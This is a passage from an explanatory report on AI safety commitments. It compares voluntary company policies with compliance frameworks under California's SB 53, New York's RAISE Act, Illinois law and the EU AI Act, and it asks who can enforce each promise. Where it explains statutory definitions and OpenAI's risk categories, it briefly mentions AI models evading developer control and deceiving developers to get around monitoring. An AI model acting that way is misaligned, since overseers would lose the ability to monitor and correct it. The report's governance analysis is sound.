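# The gap between advertised and enforceable scope in AI safety commitments

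## What AI safety documents promise and what makes a promise binding

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they assess dangerous capabilities, reports on new models, joint pledges with other companies and, lately, filings for investors. Some of the safety statements in these documents create duties that a court or public official can enforce, but many do not, and both kinds often appear side by side in the same document.

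In the introduction to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, OpenAI writes, "We build for safety at every step". A page later, it says its risk processes apply to models that meet certain legal definitions and that it has deployed externally. They apply to models in internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. Someone who read only the sentence about safety at every step would expect the processes to cover every model at every stage.

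The advertised scope of a document is everything a reasonable reader would take it to promise, based on its title, summary and publicity. Its enforceable scope is the part that an identified person or body can compel the company to honour or penalise it for breaking. A wide gap between the two does not prove bad faith, and it reveals little about what happens inside the company. A company that promises less in public may well have the stronger internal process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management, but could not determine from the published text whether the commitments translate into practice.

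### Where the power to enforce comes from

A safety promise usually gets legal force from a contract or from a statute.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. In the English and American tradition it needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. A customer who pays for access to a model has given consideration. When a company announces on its website that it will test its models carefully, nobody has paid for the announcement or promised anything back, so there is usually no contract. (Courts do sometimes enforce a bare promise when somebody reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. That person has to prove the reliance, which is hard when the promise was a general statement to the world.)

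A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds the people and companies it covers whether or not they agreed to it. The legislature normally has a regulator or another public official enforce it, with the power to investigate, fine or sue. It may also give people harmed by a breach the right to sue. If it doesn't, they can complain to the official, who may or may not act.

A remedy is what the winner of a case obtains. It can be money to make good a loss, a court order to do something or stop doing it, or a penalty that the company pays to the state. Even a binding duty can carry a small remedy, and a company may then prefer to pay rather than comply.

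### Seven kinds of document

A company policy is a safety framework that a company adopts voluntarily, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company writes it partly for its own staff and partly for the public, governments and competitors. Anthropic calls its version "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". By default, such a policy has the same standing as any other internal rulebook, and the company can rewrite it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

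Those new laws produced the compliance framework, which the company still writes itself, but now for a regulator. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Breaking such a framework can therefore mean breaking the law. The older policies remain in place. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and, separately, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which "remains our voluntary safety policy". A newcomer would find it hard to tell from the titles which of the two has a statute behind it.

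Developers publish a model card or system card with a new model for customers, researchers and the press. It covers test results, known limitations and safeguards. Most of a card is description rather than promise, so the legal question is usually whether the description was true. The distinction is a little less clear where a statute requires reporting. OpenAI, for instance, records its risk assessments in a model report to meet its legal duties and also publishes details of them in system cards.

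Companies make voluntary pledges together or to a government, with the public as the audience and no legal penalty for breaking them. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, seven of which signed in July and eight in September. The wording was narrower than the public announcement suggested. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the July text covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that excluded every model then on the market.

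A prospectus is the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares. Securities law makes the company answerable to those investors for false or misleading statements in it, so its legal status is quite different from a pledge's. The preliminary prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a current example. Anthropic notes on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of share sales, has not judged its "accuracy or adequacy", so filing it is not an official endorsement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company had little to tell everyone else about the risks to them. This is a fair complaint about the public record but a weaker one about a prospectus, which the law requires for the protection of people buying shares. Readers who want to know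 what Anthropic owes the public have to look elsewhere.

A patent is a government-granted right to exclude others from using an invention. Its numbered claims define that right, and its specification describes the invention, often in expansive terms. Neither part obliges the owner to use the invention, although patents are easy to misread as safety commitments. For example, a company can patent a method for shutting down a misbehaving model and never install it.

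Finally, there are signed agreements between two or more named parties. Courts enforce these by default, but outsiders generally cannot sue on them. For example, Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that vendors that store or process its data accept extra contractual security terms, including independent audits. If a vendor skips the audit, Anthropic can sue. Members of the public have no comparable contract with Anthropic about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

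### Obligation, precision and delegation

A document's type gives only a first guess at how binding it is, because one document can contain both firm duties and vague aspirations. A finer measure comes from international law, where scholars have long studied formal texts that no police force enforces. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Their standard example of hard law, a US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant, rates high on all three: it is binding, its requirement is unambiguous, and agencies and courts apply it. "Soft" law is weaker on at least one dimension.

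Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds someone. Abbott and colleagues place unconditional duties, in language that shows an intent to be bound, at the top of the scale. Duties with conditions or escape clauses (wording that lets a party out) come next, then exhortation, and finally an express denial that the text binds anyone. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* ranks high because a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so it must do what the framework sets out as well as publish it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that accompanies the Responsible Scaling Policy, ranks at the bottom because Anthropic states that the goals "are not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, notes the same disclaimer and adds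 that, by Anthropic's own account, falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. This gives Anthropic a reputational stake in meeting the goals, which may count for something, but not a legal one.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit with an instruction not to drive recklessly. The legislature sets a speed limit in advance, whereas a standard like "recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts, what was unacceptable. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report "every 3-6 months" is close to a speed limit. OpenAI's statement in its governance framework that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" is a standard that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A precise rule is not necessarily strict, though. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive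 slowly" than for a limit of 55, and a drafter can use exact language to create a loophole.

Delegation is the extent to which outsiders have authority to interpret a rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. It ranges from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, to bargaining between the parties. Compliance frameworks score high again because a public official can take a company to court over them. The Responsible Scaling Policy scores low because Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of its own staff. Anthropic brings in outsiders for some tasks, including a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewer can only report and cannot order the company to act.

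Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar verdict by a different method. Rost asks whether an overseer can see what the company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates the US regime for AI medical devices "strong" because the regulator can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. Of the six arrangements compared, Rost finds "the weakest institutional design" in the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories. These are one analyst's judgments, as Rost acknowledges, and another could reasonably differ on the borderline cases.

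The combination of scores matters more than each score alone. OpenAI's "appropriate safety mitigations" has high obligation, low precision and high delegation. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, has the same profile. It bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent over a century working out what that covers. Anthropic's reporting promise has the reverse profile, as does the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a fairly precise East-West accord that the signatories deliberately kept non-binding. Vague wording can therefore still work where a court can give it meaning. It does the most damage where the company interprets its own text, because the company then decides every doubtful case and has an interest in the answer.

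The scheme needs one adjustment for companies. Abbott and colleagues were writing mainly about states, which mostly face a court only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. A company is always subject to national law, so a regulator or judge may have power over a document that mentions neither. The reader has to look outside the text for that power.

None of this makes hard law better than soft law, and Abbott and colleagues decline to rank them. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why governments, firms and activists often choose softer arrangements. People also keep promises for reasons other than legal force, such as reputation, and soft promises sometimes become more precise or binding. The 1985 ozone treaty was binding but mostly urged states to act, and two years later states added the detailed Montreal Protocol. Something similar has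 begun with safety frameworks, which companies wrote voluntarily before California required them.

### Seven questions for any promise

A reader can take one sentence at a time and ask who owes the duty, what they must do and when, who decides whether the condition is met, how the promise can change, who can enforce it, and what the remedy is. Anthropic's sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a good first example because it is plain. The answers below all come from the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

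| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Anthropic ("we"). |
| To do what? | Publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It may redact the public version. |
| When? | Every three to six months. A new model does not by itself trigger a full report. |
| Who decides whether the condition is met? | Anyone can check the date. Anthropic decides which internal models the report must cover. |
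| How can the promise change? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it. |
| Who can enforce it? | Management and the board. The policy gives no outsider a right to demand the report. |
| With what remedy? | "Corrective action" inside the company, and in serious cases a notice to the board. |

Even a plainly worded promise to publish a report has to be read with the rest of the document, which sets out which models the report must cover. The report must cover any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must cover other internal models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose certain risks and that these significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier report. A member of the public could immediately tell that a report was late but would have a hard time showing that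 it had left out a model it should have covered.

The first question is often hard to answer because large companies operate through several legal entities, and a claimant has to sue the right one. OpenAI's governance framework is more explicit on this point. It lists OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for compliance with the European code.

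The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, about changes to the policy, but it doesn't need consent from anyone outside the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In principle, the board could lengthen the six months to twelve before a deadline arrived without Anthropic breaking any commitment, though the published record of changes would show the extension.

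The promise has more internal safeguards than the table suggests. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It may tell the public about a serious breach but has not promised to.

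The last two answers change most when a statute backs the promise. According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53, developers with revenues above $500 million must comply with their published frameworks, and the state's Attorney General enforces this duty. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. For the smallest company subject to this duty, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

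## Finding the law that gives a safety framework force

California's SB 53 leaves the largest AI developers to write their own safety rules and makes it unlawful to break them. New York and Illinois have since copied much of the wording. To find out whether a particular promise is enforceable, a reader therefore needs both the statute, which determines the companies, models and risks covered, and the company's safety framework, which determines what the company has to do about them.

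### Who and what SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the Act as California passed it. Its definitions of the model, the developer and the risk settle most questions about what the Act covers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and follow it.

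Computing power is a convenient test because a company can work out in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. But it measures what went into training a model, so a company that learns to train more efficiently could build a more capable model that falls below the threshold. The framework duty applies to a developer's frontier models, so it would not cover the new model even if it covered the company's older, weaker ones. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a model crosses the threshold, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

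The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty for lawmakers, which is that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign models. The California Legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to amend the Act to adopt them.

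The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A billion-dollar cyberattack that a human criminal closely directs, with a model's help, seems to fall outside the definition, as does harm that builds up over many small incidents.

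The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the duty to comply arguably doesn't extend to a promise about child safety, even if a company puts it in the same document as binding promises.

### What a covered developer must do

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds (the points at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk), what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must then comply with the framework. If a company writes that an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons, and then releases one without the test, it has broken its framework and therefore the statute, even though the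 statute itself does not require that test.

The company can rewrite the framework without anyone's permission. It must review the text at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The public may not learn of a weakened promise until a month after it takes effect. A later change presumably wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, so it helps to keep dated copies.

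Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

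Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use. Instead, a large developer sends summaries of any assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

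Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft under this provision until somebody was hurt. Loss of control also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

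Finally, the Act bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. The Act exempts a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly announces that all the tests are complete may still put the company in breach. The ban isn't limited to documents that the Act requires, and its wording could cover a blog post or an interview.

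Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but the legislature didn't define how to count violations. A company that skips a promised test on four models may have committed one violation or four, so the maximum could be $1 million or $4 million.

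The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. A statute can therefore use "shall" for a duty with no stated consequence. The clause also gives the Attorney General no express power to stop a release or take a model off the market.

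The Act gives employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents a separate right to sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. They can ask a court for an order against the employer and recover their legal fees if they win. Everyone else keeps the rights they already had under other laws. Someone injured by a model might bring an ordinary negligence claim, for example, but SB 53 doesn't give that person a new claim for breach of the framework.

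### Why a company that promises little can comply easily

Most of the Act's requirements concern the existence and honesty of the framework, and the company decides nearly everything about how demanding it is.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it defines and assesses them | Where the thresholds lie |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them | Which safeguards, and how strong |
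| Outside testing | Describe its approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | Who tests, what they test and how often |
| Release decisions | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards beforehand | How much risk is acceptable |
| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | What to change |
| Summaries on internal use | Send them to the state regularly | The schedule, if it is reasonable |

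Suppose one company promises an independent test before every release, while a competitor promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". Both then release a model without an independent test. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they did the same thing and the first may have the better safety record overall. Under a rule like this, cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less.

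Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar criticism when members of Congress were considering national rules. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. A minimum would protect the public from a company that promises little, which a duty to keep one's own promises can't do.

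The Act puts some limits on how little a company can promise. The company must address all ten subjects, and the Attorney General could argue that a framework with an empty answer on one of them is not a "compliant document". The strength of that argument is uncertain because the Act sets no minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

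The same report gives the best case for the Act's approach. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices, and it produces evidence legislators can use later. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

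This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, since they could be obsolete within a year. It is less persuasive against a general minimum, such as a duty to take reasonable care. New York's legislature tried something close to that.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the June version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

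The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the core of the RAISE Act with text modelled on SB 53 and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Articles written before the amendments can therefore be badly misleading about the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

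New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A few differences in wording affect how much a framework is worth:

- A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects. This gives the Attorney General a better argument against a framework made up of generalities.
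- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. California gives them 15 days.
- If a company wants to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months, the state office has to agree to the schedule.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the administrative costs. An office in the Department of Financial Services can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

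The same office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. New York can therefore demand more information from companies without a new statute. The Act doesn't clearly give the office power to set minimum safety standards, so the companies would still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The Attorney General sues for the main penalties, and the Act expressly creates no private right to sue.

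The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this requirement as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology lobbyists also fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

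The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The audit duty begins the same day, except that a developer that newly crosses the revenue threshold gets at least 90 days. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it published, but may restrict note-taking and copying.

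The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

An audit makes it harder for a company to break a promise undetected. Without one, an Attorney General would have to hear of the breach from the company, an employee or an outsider. But the auditor measures the company against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

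The rest of the Illinois law is close to the laws it was modeled on. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and failing to arrange an audit counts as a violation. Like California's SB 53, the law requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine also presents this channel as an advance on SB 53. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

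California may soon overtake both. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Baseline standards would directly address weak promises, but for now the plan is only a proposal and nobody can enforce it.

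### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes safety duties regardless of what a company has promised. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a model's most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case because of what they can do, according to Third Way, a US think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, observes that such differences over definitions and scope may seem small but have often blocked legislation.

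A provider of one of these models must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The main difference from SB 53 is in mitigation, since a Californian company must describe its approach to safeguards and follow that description, whereas a European regulator can ask whether the safeguards were adequate.

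These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, asks companies to write a safety framework, report on each model before release and define in advance which risks they will accept. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

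Meta refused to sign the code, but it owes the same statutory duties as any other provider whose model meets the definition. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed must show this by other adequate means. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore mainly changes how a company proves its compliance. The company's framework becomes important evidence, but the duty the Commission enforces comes from the Act.

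The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gives the Commission power to fine these providers from 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the European market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that comes to $1.5 billion, and California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the same sum. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. (It proposed amendments in November 2025, mostly about other parts of the Act, so anyone relying on these dates should check the current consolidated text.)

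### Whether federal law could override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is known as pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Congress pre-empted the framework duty, a company's compliance framework could become a voluntary policy again, even if its text stayed the same.

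On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies need a court to agree with them or a power that Congress has already given them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since the order on the ground that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

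Congress could pre-empt state laws, which the president can't do. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the same week OpenAI published a plan for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses that plan. The details of any such bill would matter to anyone relying on a framework, because Congress could keep the duty and change only who enforces it, or remove the duty without replacing it.

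States have kept legislating. Fortune (2026) reported that the Illinois bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties and that its sponsor dismissed the president's threats. In late October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and that a court fight over Colorado's AI law was continuing. A company therefore can't treat the executive order as a release from its duties in California, or from those about to begin in New York and Illinois.

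California and New York may also let a developer meet its state incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois has a similar arrangement that can cover the rest of its Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

The table gives the main duties and the highest penalties under each law for the largest developers.

| Law | Covered party | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
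|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models with a link to New York | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures |
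| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, filing from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for filings | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain security | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

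## Separating the compliance document from the company's own policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two documents that look like the company's safety rules. One is a compliance framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow, and the other is a company policy. To know whether a promise is enforceable, a reader has to check which document it is in before studying its wording.

The best evidence that a document is the compliance document is a statement by the company saying so. Near the start of its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), OpenAI writes that under SB 53 "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework "will serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Titles are much less reliable. Microsoft also has a document called the Frontier Governance Framework, but METR's *Common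 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists it alongside company policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework.

One document can also have a different status in different places. In California, OpenAI's governance framework is the text that the company must follow. In Europe, OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of a fuller Safety & Security Framework, so the public there apparently sees only an outline of what OpenAI has told the regulator. (In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) had asked the state not to duplicate the European code, so it is no surprise that one document now serves both laws.)

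### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) predates SB 53 and overlaps with the governance framework, but the two frameworks differ on most of the points that determine whether a promise applies.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Less developed "research categories" include autonomous replication |
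| Severity of harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Models covered | Those that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds |
| Internal use | In some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight | Covers risks from misaligned models in internal use |
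| Capability levels | Three tiers for most categories, with no specific safeguards attached | "High" and "Critical", each of which triggers safeguards |

On the first two rows, the binding document is broader than the voluntary one. An incident that killed a hundred people would meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe but fall well short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's categories in April 2025, but harmful manipulation now appears in the governance framework because the European code covers it. OpenAI has yet to define tiers for it.

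The Preparedness Framework covers a broader range of models than the compliance document. If OpenAI trained a dangerous model with too little computing power to meet either legal definition, only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, would cover it.

The last row probably matters most. Under the Preparedness Framework, as The Decoder explains, a model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. In the governance framework, OpenAI describes what a model can do at each tier but doesn't tie specific safeguards to any tier. It promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly by "a holistic judgment".

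In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This is close to the governance framework's description of Tier 3 for cyber offence. But OpenAI announced the finding under the Preparedness Framework, where it triggers stronger safeguards, whereas Tier 3 refers back to the general test of acceptable risk. California's Attorney General could sue over a failure of that test but would first have to show that the risk was unacceptable.

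This doesn't make the Preparedness Framework (PF) especially strict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, welcomes its attention to misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) during internal use, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

### Which document bound OpenAI before May 2026

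SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI released the governance framework on 28 May. The Act required OpenAI to have a published framework during the five months in between, and the Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate for that document.

A dispute from that February supports this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required, and thereby violating SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was confident it had complied with the Act. It argued that the watchdog had misread the Preparedness Framework, whose wording it admitted was ambiguous. If some other document had been its SB 53 framework, OpenAI could have answered much more simply that the Preparedness Framework had no legal force,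 but in Nolan's account it didn't.

The Preparedness Framework was most likely the binding text until late May, when OpenAI could move its legal duty to a new document without changing the Framework. That the Framework was binding is an inference from how OpenAI argued. OpenAI may have had other reasons to argue that way, since defending the release by calling its best-known safety policy unenforceable would have looked terrible.

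The move also affects what the Midas Project could allege in future. Its complaint depended on a specific rule requiring safeguards against a model going rogue when its cybersecurity risk is high. The governance framework has no equivalent rule, so a similar complaint about a model released today would have to rely on the word "appropriate" or on the test of acceptable risk.

### Anthropic's two documents

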